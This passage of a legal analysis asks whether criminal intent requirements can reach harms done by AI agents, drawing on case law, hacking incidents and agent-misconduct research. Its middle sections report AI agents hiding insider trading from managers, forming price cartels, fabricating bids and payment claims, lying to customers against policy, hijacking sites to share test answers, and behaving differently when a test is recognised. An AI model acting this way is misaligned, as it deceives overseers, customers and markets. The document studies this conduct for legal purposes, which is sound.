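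National regulators must be able to take back the profits from a violation and impose fines, with maximums of at least €5 million for individuals and €15 million or 15 percent of annual turnover for companies. They consider the offender's degree of responsibility when setting the amount, so a firm that genuinely did not expect its agent's conduct might pay less. The ban also applies, as national law provides, to individuals who took part in the decision to carry out the activity for the firm. It is unclear whether a manager who approved the agent took part in a decision to spoof.

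Criminal liability comes from a separate law, the European Union's *Directive 2014/57* (2014), which says criminal penalties show stronger social disapproval than administrative ones. Its *Article 5 Market manipulation* (2014) requires member states to make manipulation a crime "at least in serious cases and when committed intentionally." The article also leaves out orders that are only likely to mislead. If nobody intended the agent to spoof, the firm could face a large fine, but EU law would not require member states to treat the spoofing as a crime.

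### The supermarket president

American law goes further in a few fields and lets courts convict individual managers without proof of intent. In late 1971, federal inspectors found rodent droppings and gnawed packages in a Baltimore warehouse owned by Acme Markets, a food chain with 874 stores. The government had warned the company's president, John Park, about similar conditions in Philadelphia the year before. After receiving a letter about Baltimore, Park learned that a subordinate was dealing with the problem and left it to him. Inspectors returned in March 1972 and again found contaminated food.

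The supermarket chain Acme pleaded guilty to storing food in a rodent-infested warehouse. A jury convicted its president, John Park, on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld his convictions, although nobody suggested that he intended the contamination. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors had to prove that Park's position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Justice Stewart agreed with the Court's standard, which he called "the language of negligence", but dissented because he thought the jury instructions were circular.

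A similar law for AI billing would let prosecutors charge the hospital's chief executive, whom they cannot convict through respondeat superior. She might say that she was powerless because nobody could predict what the agent would do. The Court answered Park that even if no executive could control daily conditions in 874 stores, one could still prevent basic sanitary violations in 16 warehouses. That reasoning suggests that the hospital's chief executive, though unable to read every invoice, could order regular checks or refuse to use an agent that nobody could check.

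Prosecutors could not use the doctrine this way under the existing health care fraud statute, because the doctrine applies only to laws that do not require awareness of wrongdoing. It is also easier to defend for a $50 fine than for the ten years in prison that health care fraud can bring.

### Fraud and honest mistakes

Suppose Congress dropped the fraud statute's knowledge and intent requirements for invoices prepared by AI agents. A hospital that submitted a false invoice because its agent misread a doctor's notes would then commit the same crime as one that set out to cheat the government. Calling both fraud would make the word much less informative and would condemn people for lying when they had made a mistake.

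The food law in *Park* avoided this by having two levels of punishment. An ordinary violation carried up to one year in prison, while a violation with intent to defraud or mislead carried up to three. Congress could likewise leave the fraud statute unchanged and create a lesser offense, with a different name and a modest penalty, for failing to take reasonable care over an agent's invoices.

That would still treat similar hospitals differently. If a human clerk carelessly chose the wrong codes, her hospital would have committed no crime, but a hospital whose agent made the same mistake might have. Ayres and Balkin's principle that nobody should owe less care for using an AI agent does not justify prosecuting anyone for less fault. Their defenders could answer that a clerk tempted to cheat has to fear prison and an agent does not, so the hospital must take more care with the agent. This is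 a good reason to punish carelessness that lets an agent inflate bills systematically, but a poor reason to punish ordinary coding errors, since the threat of a fraud charge does not deter clerks from making them either. Congress could treat the two hospitals alike by applying the lesser offense to all billing, but that would also make criminals of careless clerks and their employers.

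## Keeping the requirement of personal intent

Congress could also leave the fraud statute unchanged. The hospital might still have to repay the government, but nobody would be guilty of fraud. Supporters accept that some harmful acts by AI agents will go unpunished under criminal law, but they think the alternatives are worse.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, people took versions of this view for different reasons. Former Justice Department officials such as Leonard Bailey and Kiran Raj doubted that the hacking statute fit the facts, and the FBI's director wanted to pursue people who build models in order to commit crimes. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) pointed out that a "rogue" agent may have no malicious intent and may just be pursuing its assigned goal by methods that exceed its authority. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, an essay by a technology writer, argues that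 there is no such thing as negligent hacking. It finds no defendant with the required intent, because OpenAI's staff didn't intend the break-in and treating the model as the culprit would amount to making it a legal person.

Most of these people were describing current law rather than defending it. The best defense of requiring personal intent starts with what can happen to individuals when the law drops that requirement.

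### Punishment for somebody else's act

On a Sunday in August 1981, an employee at a convenience store in Peachtree City, Georgia, sold wine to a minor. The city prosecuted Melvin Davis, who was president of the chain of about 100 stores and held this store's wine license. Davis did not know about the sale, but a local ordinance made license holders responsible for their employees' conduct. The municipal court fined him $200 and gave him a suspended 60-day jail sentence.

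In *Davis v. City of Peachtree City* (1983), the Supreme Court of Georgia held that this violated due process. The court accepted that the threat of prosecution would make license holders supervise their staff more carefully, and that not having to prove what an employer knew would be convenient for prosecutors. But a conviction would damage Davis's reputation and future even though he had done nothing wrong, and the city could have used civil fines or revoked the license instead. The court refused to make an exception even for small criminal fines.

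Other courts have been less strict about fines. Jacksonville, Florida, made the owners of adult entertainment businesses criminally liable for what their employees did within the scope of their authority. An owner's first five convictions could each bring up to ten days in jail, and each later one required at least 20. In *Lady J. Lingerie, Inc. v. City of Jacksonville* (1999), the Eleventh Circuit struck down the jail terms but not the fines. The court held that an owner's power to prevent a violation was enough to justify a fine, but that imprisonment required proof that the owner was more personally to blame.

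If a legislature made managers criminally liable for whatever an AI agent did, these decisions would give the hospital's finance director a good argument against going to prison. But they do not guarantee that prosecutors would have to prove her intent. The Eleventh Circuit required proof that the individual had an unlawful intent *or* committed an unlawful act, and it declined to decide whether the Constitution always requires a guilty mind for imprisonment. A legislature could therefore make it a crime to deploy a billing agent without checking its work, because if the finance director did so, she would have committed the unlawful act herself.

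A person can also be personally blameworthy for carelessness. The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) upheld three-month prison sentences for Jack and Peter DeCoster, executives of an egg company that shipped eggs contaminated with salmonella. They had pleaded guilty to misdemeanors as responsible corporate officers, and the government did not have to prove they knew of the violation. FDA Law Blog's *The Biggest Park Doctrine Ruling in Over 40 Years?* reports that all three judges appeared to think prison would violate due process if the liability were purely vicarious. But the lead opinion reasoned that an officer who fails to prevent a violation is himself blameworthy. In *United States v. Austin DeCoster*, Judge Gruender agreed to uphold the sentences because the trial court had found the two men negligent.

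This matters for a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced in the fall of 2026. The bill would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), says a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. It also reports that Senator Murphy said executives might even go to jail. "Should have known" is a negligence standard. After the Eighth Circuit's decision in *DeCoster*, a careless executive could not count on the due process cases to defeat such a law, although *DeCoster* involved a misdemeanor and short sentences.

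The Constitution thus gives more protection against punishment for holding a particular job than against punishment for carelessness. Anyone who wants to keep careless people out of prison has to rely on the moral argument in *Morissette* that serious punishment should be reserved for wrongs people choose to commit. That argument is persuasive for a felony like health care fraud, but much less so for a modest penalty that a manager could avoid by checking a sample of invoices.

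### Less protection for companies

In March 1993, police in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, sent a 19-year-old student to buy whiskey at a Hy-Vee grocery store. Two employees handled the sale without asking for identification. Prosecutors charged the company but neither employee, and a magistrate fined the company $200.

In *State v. Hy Vee Food Stores, Inc* (1995), Hy-Vee relied on *Davis* and similar cases, but the South Dakota Supreme Court replied that those cases concerned individuals. A company cannot go to jail, and the court saw a fine as a penalty on the business that profits from illegal sales. Hy-Vee's written policy against selling alcohol to minors made no difference. Justice Amundson dissented and would have required proof that the company knew of the sale or authorized it.

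Iowa's courts have been more lenient toward companies. LexPlug's case summary, *State v. Casey's General Stores, Inc*, describes a 1998 decision about cashiers who sold alcohol to minors against company policy. Iowa's Supreme Court read the statute as requiring fault, so the companies were not guilty unless senior managers had authorized or tolerated the sales. Two years later, an Iowa appeals court went further by applying due process. According to Peterson and Nolette, the court reasoned that vicarious criminal liability is acceptable only if the penalty is slight, the conviction carries no damaging stigma and the conduct was at least negligent.

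Under the Iowa Supreme Court's approach, the hospital could argue in its defense that it had told its billing agent to obey the law, at least until senior managers began tolerating the false codes. Federal courts, following *New York Central*, generally don't allow this defense. The fairness argument is therefore strong for the finance director and fairly weak for the hospital. The hospital's real protection is the wording of the fraud statute, which Congress could change.

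### The hacking law's bad record

Supporters of strict intent requirements also worry about how prosecutors would use a broader law, and the CFAA gives them good reason. Congress passed it in 1986, when the internet had about 2,000 computers. *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), from the digital civil liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls the statute outdated and vague because it bans access "without authorization" but doesn't explain what that means. Courts have disagreed about what it covers.

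Security researchers have suffered from this uncertainty. They look for weaknesses in other people's systems, sometimes without an invitation, so that the owners can fix them before criminals find them. EFF's *It's Time to Reboot Our Draconian, Outdated Computer Crime Law* (2022) asked Congress to protect such work. That year the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith research. Bailey had helped develop the policies behind this change, which a later administration could reverse.

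The best-known defendant, Aaron Swartz, was not a security researcher. Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* reports that Swartz, who died before trial, faced 13 felony counts and up to 35 years in prison for downloading large numbers of academic articles that he was entitled to read.

The Ninth Circuit had this history in mind when it ruled for Perplexity in August 2026. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* quotes the judges' warning that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping the shopping assistant access the store. The judges thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted that.

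A lower mental standard could put researchers at risk again. Suppose a researcher has permission to test one company's servers and uses an AI agent, which follows a connection into a supplier's network that she has no permission to enter. Under the present CFAA she has committed no crime, because she didn't intend to enter that network. If recklessness were enough, whether she faced prison could depend on what a prosecutor thought of her precautions.

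But the CFAA's history is a better argument for defining "authorization" than for requiring intent. Swartz downloaded the articles on purpose, and researchers usually mean to enter the systems they test, so the word "intentionally" did little to protect them. Congress could also lower the mental standard for a narrow group, such as companies that test hacking agents with the safeguards off, and keep the current standard for everyone else.

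The worry about prosecutors' discretion is harder to answer. The former cybercrime prosecutor Michael Zweiback told Tucker that if an escaped agent did substantial damage, the Justice Department would have to decide whether it wanted to "make an example" of the company. TechCrunch, which Techdirt quotes, suggests that prosecutors might have been more eager to bring charges if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company. A law that most AI labs have arguably broken would leave the government free to decide for bad reasons which of them to prosecute.

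### Whether the law should single out AI

Bailey's doubts about amending the CFAA reflect a common view that laws should be neutral about technology. A fraud statute that covers letters, faxes and emails alike does not need rewriting each time people start committing fraud through a new medium. A special offense for AI agents would need a definition of an AI agent, and companies would have an incentive to build software that fell just outside it. An ordinary billing program with a badly written rule can send the government the same false invoice as a sophisticated agent and cause the same loss.

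Critics of the existing rule appeal to neutrality too. Pixel Envy's *Who Is Legally to Blame for Autonomous A.I. Hacks?* objects to the idea that "obviously illegal things somehow become a grey area" when a valuable AI company is responsible. Paul Ohm makes a similar point by comparing the agents to OpenAI employees. A law hardly seems neutral if it convicts a hospital when a clerk issues false bills but not when a program does.

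The two sides use the word differently. Defenders of the intent requirement want the same rule to apply to every technology, while critics want the same harm to have the same consequences. An intent requirement can't do both once machines take over people's work.

Even without AI, replacing a person with a machine can mean that nobody commits an offence that requires intent. If a warehouse guard beats a visitor, he commits assault. If the owner replaces the guard with an automatic gate, and it malfunctions and crushes the visitor's arm, the owner may owe damages. Nobody has committed assault, though, and few people would see this as a special exemption for gates.

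The comparison with a malfunctioning gate is weaker for an AI agent. The gate doesn't make money for its owner, whereas the billing agent brings in extra revenue by taking the same steps as a dishonest clerk. Congress hasn't treated neutrality as a firm rule either, since the CFAA is itself a law about one technology. Neutrality is a good reason to write any new offense around conduct rather than to rule one out altogether. For example, the offense could be releasing software that one knows is likely to break into other people's computers, whether or not anyone calls it AI.

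### What civil law can and cannot reach

An unpunished act matters less if the law can deal with it in other ways. Peterson and Nolette think civil statutes with double or triple damages could be a sufficient deterrent in many cases. Legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say more frequent hacks could make it easier to argue in negligence suits that a breach was foreseeable. Some experts who spoke to Johnson wanted the Federal Trade Commission to treat hacks by AI agents as an unfair or deceptive practice and fine the developers.

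Private agreements can also help. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) concludes that businesses that don't want AI agents on their sites will have to rely mainly on contract terms and technical safeguards. This approach suits Amazon, which can set terms for its customers, but it would do little for a company whose servers an agent enters with a stranger's password. Techdirt adds that a platform unable to sue an assistant's maker under the CFAA may instead threaten the assistant's users.

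A victim also has to know about the harm. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers. OpenAI disclosed neither incident until outside researchers discovered it, and it probably had no legal duty to disclose them. AI transparency laws in California, Illinois and New York require developers to report only very serious incidents, such as those that kill or injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. To get information about smaller incidents, governments must use powers under other laws or sue.

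Even a victim who knows may have little to claim. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, notes that the CFAA lets people sue if a violation causes them damage or loss. Hugging Face could probably prove a loss, because it had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, but it has chosen not to sue. The false tip about unsolved murders cost the Philadelphia police so little that suing would hardly be worthwhile. A prosecutor can act without a victim who is willing to sue, but so can a state attorney general with a civil claim like California's.

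Private suits work less well for wrongs against a market. Spoofing may cost each trader only a few dollars, and most will never find out who misled them. The CFTC can bring a civil case on the public's behalf, but the ban on spoofing requires intent in civil cases too, so civil law doesn't close the gap. The government has an easier case when it is the victim of false billing, because the False Claims Act covers recklessness, though not carelessness.

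Finally, some defendants may treat damages as a cost of doing business. Suppose false billing earns a hospital $2 million and the government has a one in four chance of discovering it. Triple damages would be $6 million, so the expected cost is $1.5 million, and the hospital can expect to profit unless it also faces other penalties. Triple damages alone remove the expected profit only if the chance of discovery is at least one in three.

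Defenders of the intent requirement can fairly reply that if a hospital makes this calculation about a scheme it knows of, its managers are knowingly letting the false bills go out, and prosecutors can charge them with fraud under the existing statute. This reply does not work for managers who know only that billing agents sometimes cheat and decide that checking is too expensive. They may be reckless, but it would be hard to prove that they intended to defraud anyone. A criminal conviction also might not change the company's calculation, since its punishment would usually be another fine.

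The argument that civil suits make criminal charges unnecessary also depends on civil liability remaining available. According to Tucker, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in 2026 that AI labs wanted to be exempt from liability and that he opposed this. A lab cannot reasonably make that argument while asking for protection from civil suits.

Above the Law says OpenAI has a very good case that it is not criminally responsible, because it tried to contain its models and removing safeguards is normal in such tests. But the article finds "It's OK if a robot does it" an unsatisfying answer, and mentions a proposal by the scholars Mark Fenwick and Stefan Wrbka to give AI models a form of corporate personhood. Each model could then hold its own insurance policy, with contributions from developers and users. The insurance could pay victims without establishing anyone's intent, but it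 doesn't require a new kind of legal person, because a legislature could make developers and deployers buy it themselves.

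## Whether an agent's records can prove intent

If the law continues to require intent, someone has to prove it. AI agents leave far more written records than people do. An embezzler seldom writes down why he is moving the money, but an agent may write a paragraph of reasoning before every step. How useful these records are to a court depends on whether agents commit wrongs that look deliberate without being told to, and whether the records show why.

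### The trading agent that hid a tip

In 2023 the AI safety organization Apollo Research had GPT-4 act as a stock-trading agent. Under pressure to perform, the agent traded on inside information and hid this from its manager. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but researchers still use the scenario.

*When Agents Collude* (2026) describes a version with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The agent gets a tip about a merger from a colleague, Sally, and makes the trade. In its private reasoning, it plans a report "tactfully omitting any reference to insider information", and in the report it attributes the trade to public market data. When the manager asks whether it knew about the merger, the agent privately decides not to mention Sally's message and again gives public data as the only basis for the trade.

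Those notes would be close to a confession if a human trader had written them. But this is one transcript from a weak model, so it illustrates what incriminating records look like but doesn't show how often agents produce them.

Another 2026 paper, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, turns the scenario into a controlled experiment. The agent loses the trade and its profits in one version if its report admits to using inside information, and in another if the report does not admit this. The experiment also varies what the manager knows. This design is a good way to test for a purpose, because an agent that omits its source only when the omission protects its profits is probably hiding something. If it omits the source in both versions, it may just write short reports.

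### Agents running simulated businesses

Agents also misbehave in less contrived settings. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI models in business simulations, to have 20 models run a vending machine business for a simulated year. The researchers instructed the models to maximize profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that agents invented company policies to avoid refunds. Three of them formed a price-fixing cartel, which broke up when one discovered another undercutting the agreed prices. Soltes says the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents' reasoning logs can sometimes be read as resembling mens rea.

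*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti et al., 2026) measured how often this happens in 2,583 emails that agents running on 13 models sent each other in the multi-agent version of the same simulation. An AI judge classified each email, a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records, and a second AI judge read the reasoning that preceded the email. The study classified 12.6 percent of the emails as false, manipulative, collusive or threatening. About 65 percent of these contained false factual claims, and about 21 percent involved collusion. Repeating the analysis with AI judges from two other companies gave overall rates of 11.5 and 10.4 percent.

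The reasoning rarely confirmed a guilty purpose. Of 218 flagged emails with reasoning available, 33 (15 percent) had reasoning that explicitly confirmed the bad intent, mostly in cases of collusion. For false factual claims, the main judge found such confirmation in none of 131 emails, and the other two judges found it in 4 of 127 and 5 of 105. Soltes's description therefore fits the cartels much better than the false statements.

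Collusion is easier to prove because the messages themselves contain the plan. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, emailed a rival to suggest common prices, including $3.00 for water. In its reasoning, it listed contacting the rival about pricing as one of its tasks. Competitors who agree to fix prices break the law even if none of them carries out the agreement, so emails like this would provide most of the evidence of what they agreed.

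The agents' records would not identify a guilty person. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal enforcement at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said in May 2026 that the move to machine-assisted conversations "does not change who is accountable", according to MLex (2026). That is true when managers use software to carry out their own price-fixing deal. When two agents make the deal and no manager knows of it, it is unclear who is accountable under the existing rule. Glad listed the use of a language model as the hub of a pricing arrangement among the questions his division would keep pressing.

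A prosecutor who wants to use test results as evidence will need results for the version of the model that the defendant used, because misconduct has continued in newer models and varies between them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models had. However, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal simulations. Claude Opus 5 then set a record on the vending test while fabricating supplier bids and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

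*CoffeeBench* (2026) comes closer to an ordinary fraud case. Two agents ran competing coffee roasters, each with a revenue target. When GPT-6 Astra ran both, the firms sold each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each booked $30,000 in revenue, but neither was any richer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had the same target, turned down a similar proposal from GPT-6 Astra. In its proposal, GPT-6 Astra explained that its board looked only at revenue and had set a target of $20,000. In a real company, that message would also be evidence about the board, but only that the board wanted revenue and had chosen a bad way to measure it.

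### Separating lies from mistakes

A false statement may be an honest mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test meant to rule out honest mistakes before counting a statement as a lie. It covers 112 customer-service cases in eight fields, including billing disputes and health-insurance claims. In 64 of them, the written policy entitles the customer to something the company would rather not give.

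Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. The researchers score the conversation for lying only if the model answers correctly. In one setting, the agent then receives a business goal that favors denying the claim, with no instruction to lie. In another, it receives instructions to deny the claim and give a false explanation.

| Model | Lied with only a business goal | Lied when instructed to |
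|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

These figures are averages over simulated customers with high, medium and low trust in the agent. Across all 18 models, the rate was about a quarter when the agent had only a business goal and about 69 percent when it was told to lie.

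This is the best evidence so far that some agents say things they "know" to be false without being told to. It still falls short of what a jury would want, because a correct answer to a direct question shows only that the model could work out what the customer was owed, not that it had done so when it wrote to the customer. The differences between models may be more useful in court. If a company had seen these results and still chose a model that lied in half of such conversations, when others almost never did, it would have trouble claiming that it didn't expect the lies.

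### Scores for intentionality

Gervais and Nay looked for outward signs of purpose rather than for lies. In their first experiment, an agent had to build a web server with a login system while the researchers introduced missing software, permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. They randomly varied the order and severity of these failures over 50 trials. The agent almost never just repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often in the most severe condition, where small fixes were useless and it had to start over with a different design. Courts often treat this kind of adaptation as a sign that a person acted on purpose.

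In the second experiment, two agents negotiated over a software license 100 times. One was told to keep the cost down and obtain the source code, and the other to maximize revenue and protect its intellectual property. Every session ended in agreement. The agents invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions. Human negotiators bluff about their budgets too, so inventing them is weaker evidence of fraudulent intent than hiding an illegal tip.

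Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran both experiments and initially evaluated the results, with little human guidance. Gervais and Nay present this as further proof of autonomy, but it is also a reason for caution, because an AI system initially graded AI behavior.

Norm Ai's *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective* adds scores from human experts, who graded Anthropic's models on autonomy, persistence, signals of reliance or assent, and how far they departed from their instructions while still pursuing an intelligible goal. The average score rose from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Norm Ai has a commercial interest in the subject because it is building what it calls legal infrastructure for AI agents.

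The scores measure how purposeful an agent appears, not whether its purpose is guilty. An agent that overcame a dozen obstacles to send accurate invoices would score very well. The rise in scores may largely reflect that newer models are more capable, and it does not help a court distinguish an honest billing agent from a dishonest one.

### Why written reasoning may mislead

Even an explicit statement in an agent's reasoning needs to be read with care. Li and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer. They also had only the summary of the reasoning that the developer returns with each response, so they could not see any intent that appeared only in the full reasoning. Their 15 percent is therefore a minimum, and an innocent-looking summary is weak evidence of innocence. The summaries did show, however, that the agent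 was knowingly misrepresenting something in 69 emails that had looked harmless.

False claims about payments are a harder problem. Li and colleagues found 137 of them, and the agent could have checked every one against its bank ledger. In 73 percent of cases, it had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. If a bookkeeper read the accounts in the morning and misstated them in the afternoon, a jury might well conclude that she was lying.

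The same inference is much less reliable for an agent. Claims that agents made immediately after a relevant check were false 44 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for other claims. The difference was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the type of claim and the model, but the agents were often wrong even after checking. An agent can read the right figure and still state the wrong one, for reasons that may have nothing to do with deceit. Jurors also have no experience of how AI agents behave after reading a ledger, as they do with people.

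Records from real use can be more revealing. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of reported incidents, describes a case in which Google's Gemini used stored information about a user's experience with a software tool. When the user asked how it knew, its reasoning included a plan to conceal the source, and it claimed to have made a logical inference. The Hugging Face agents also wrote openly that their attack was unethical. *Scheming in the wild* contains no clear cases of reasoning that misrepresented the model's real motives, but it cautions that these would be difficult to notice outside an experiment. A court therefore can't assume that every agent leaves candid records, though some evidently do.

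An explanation the agent gives afterwards deserves less weight. In another incident from the same collection, an AI system presented invented trading results as real and, when questioned later, said it had done so "to sound authoritative". That may be right, but it could also be a plausible guess.

Another weakness of tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes one. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* suggests that the models in the Claude Opus 5 test recognized that they were in a simulation. If so, breaking a price agreement may have been more like bluffing in a board game than cheating a business partner. A model that suspects a safety test might also behave better than it would at work. Defendants could therefore dispute bad test results as unrepresentative, and prosecutors could do the same with good ones.

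### How courts infer intent, and who has the records

Courts have never needed direct access to anyone's thoughts to find intent. Gervais and Nay cite *Spies v. United States*, a 1943 tax case in which the Supreme Court accepted that a jury could infer intent from conduct, such as keeping two sets of books. A trading agent whose private reasoning contradicts its report to its manager has done something similar. In Michael Coscia's spoofing case, the jury inferred his intent from order records, the program's rules and its designer's testimony.

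With an AI agent, several parties may hold the relevant records:

- The deployer usually has the instructions, the log of the agent's actions and any reports it sent to staff. It also has the staff's own messages about the agent.
- The developer may have the full reasoning behind the summaries, along with the model's training history and safety tests.
- The victim has the false invoices, emails or orders, and sometimes records of the intrusion.
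- Outside testers such as Andon Labs may have published results for the same model.

Instructions can be evidence of a firm's state of mind even when they don't mention breaking the law. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, researchers told trading agents to maximize profit and to treat risk checks as another system's job. If a real firm gave that instruction but had no such system, a prosecutor could cite the instruction to argue that the firm was reckless.

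Investigators may find more evidence than they are used to. DLA Piper (2026) expects the digital trail to grow as companies move their bidding onto online platforms and AI tools. But logs are useful only if someone keeps them. Gervais and Nay suggest that regulators require logging, reviews after incidents and a record of which version of a system was running. The version record is easy to overlook, but without it an expert cannot rerun the right model.

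Yao would make the agent's log the main evidence in civil cases, because human intent is hard to prove from vague instructions and nobody can yet read a neural network's internal workings reliably enough for a court. KnownLieBench tried reading the internal workings of two models. When the models were told to deny a valid claim, an internal signal associated with the customer's entitlement weakened just before they answered. The paper warns against interpreting that signal as a measure of belief or intent.

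An agent's log can show where it departed from its task, but it may also show that no human was paying attention. Yao describes a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026 after he rejected its code. The operator had reportedly let the agent blog freely and had not read the post. The attack looks like revenge, but the same records suggest the operator had no such motive.

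### The black-box objection

Some defendants will argue that nobody could have foreseen what an opaque system would do. According to Yao's summary, the law professor Anat Lior answers that courts should ask whether the general kind of mistake was foreseeable. It is well known that agents sometimes pursue the wrong goal, even though nobody can predict which mistake an agent will make.

This answer is convincing in a negligence case, though Yao points out that it does not divide the blame among the user, deployer and developer. It is much less useful for proving intent, since a hospital can foresee errors without wanting to defraud anyone.

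It also does not show that closer supervision would have worked. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had language models set prices in a simulated two-firm market under three kinds of oversight: recording their decisions, asking them to revise a price once, and vetoing a price. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, but GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above that level under all three. A careless hospital might therefore argue that the precaution it skipped would have made no difference.

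### What the billing agent's log could prove

Suppose investigators obtain the hospital's log, and the entries for one patient are as follows:

1. The agent opened a treatment file that recorded a ten-minute appointment.
2. It looked up two billing codes and noted that the code for an hour paid more.
3. Its reasoning summary mentioned that the hospital needed revenue and that an audit of this file was unlikely.
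4. It billed the government for an hour.
5. It told the finance director that revenue was up because of "more complete coding".

The log contains 4,000 invoices like this one. Where the agent knew an audit was coming, it nearly always billed correctly.

| | What a prosecutor could prove | What a prosecutor could not prove |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | It had the correct information, chose the better-paid code and billed differently when it expected an audit | That it had the guilty mind the fraud statute requires, or that it can be a defendant |
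| The hospital (deployer) | It told the agent to maximize receipts and obey the law, kept the money, and had a log that would have revealed the problem | That anyone read the log, knew the codes were false or wanted to deceive the government |
| The developer | Its model produced the false codes, and the hospital used a particular version | That it knew about this hospital's bills or meant to help with the fraud |

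An expert could strengthen the case about the agent by asking the same version of the model, in neutral terms, which code each file supports. If it nearly always answered correctly, the hospital could hardly blame a misunderstanding of the codes. She could then rerun the files with and without the prospect of an audit, as the insider-trading experiment varied the reward for hiding a source. The defense would reply that the model might have recognized that it was being tested.

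To learn more about the developer, the prosecutor would need its own files. If the developer's safety tests had shown the model inflating bills and it sold the model to hospitals without a warning, that would be strong evidence of recklessness, but it would not show that the developer wanted this hospital to cheat.

The evidence against the agent could help defend the people at the hospital, because the fifth entry suggests that the agent misled the finance director as well as the government. To convict her, a prosecutor would need a different kind of record, such as one showing that she opened a list of mismatched codes in March and left the agent running until June.

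## Whether liability gaps weaken the incentive to deploy agents safely

A finance director who never opens the list of mismatched codes is hard to convict, so a hospital that fears prosecution has a reason not to produce the list. It may also have less reason to pay for safeguards. Economists have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly in pollution and corporate crime, and their models help explain when missing liability makes firms less careful. There is much less evidence from firms that use AI agents.

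### How much safety a firm will pay for

Let x be the amount of care a firm takes with an agent, for example by testing it, limiting its access or checking its work. Care costs C(x). The agent breaks the law with probability p(x), which falls as the firm takes more care, and a violation does harm H to other people. The firm has to pay for only a share λ of violations, and when it pays, the sanction is S. A firm that cares only about money will choose the x that minimizes

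C(x) + p(x)λS

The best x for society minimizes

C(x) + p(x)H

The firm adds care until a little more would cost as much as it saves the firm, which happens when C′(x) = −p′(x)λS. Here C′(x) is the cost of slightly more care, and −p′(x) is how much that care lowers the probability of a violation. The best level of care for society is where C′(x) = −p′(x)H. If λS is less than H, the firm takes too little care.

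Suppose a $1 million safeguard would cut the risk of a $50 million harm from 10 percent to 2 percent. It prevents an expected $4 million of harm, so it is well worth buying. But if the sanction equals the harm and the firm pays in only one case out of five, the safeguard saves the firm just $0.8 million, which is less than it costs, so the firm won't buy it.

The share λ can be low because violations go undiscovered or because the government cannot prove the required state of mind. If half of all violations are discovered and the government can prove intent in 40 percent of those, λ is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. AI agents may raise the first number, because their logs make violations easier to discover, and lower the second, because intent is harder to prove without a guilty employee.

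The usual remedy for a low λ is a larger sanction. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) sets the ideal sanction at the harm divided by the probability of detection, which would be $250 million in this example. But no sanction is large enough if λ is zero, as it is for a crime that nobody had the intent to commit. Arlen and Kraakman also cite research suggesting that people respond more to a likely small fine than to an unlikely large one, even when the expected fine is the same.

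Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, uses the same reasoning about expected liability but adds that companies often weigh ethics and reputation too. By this reasoning, a liability gap pushes a firm toward taking less care, but other pressures may be strong enough to keep it careful anyway.

### Why a firm may prefer not to know

The law professor Jennifer Arlen pointed out in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that monitoring employees can increase a firm's expected liability. Monitoring deters some wrongdoing, but it also produces evidence of the wrongdoing that remains. Expected liability rises if the second effect is larger.

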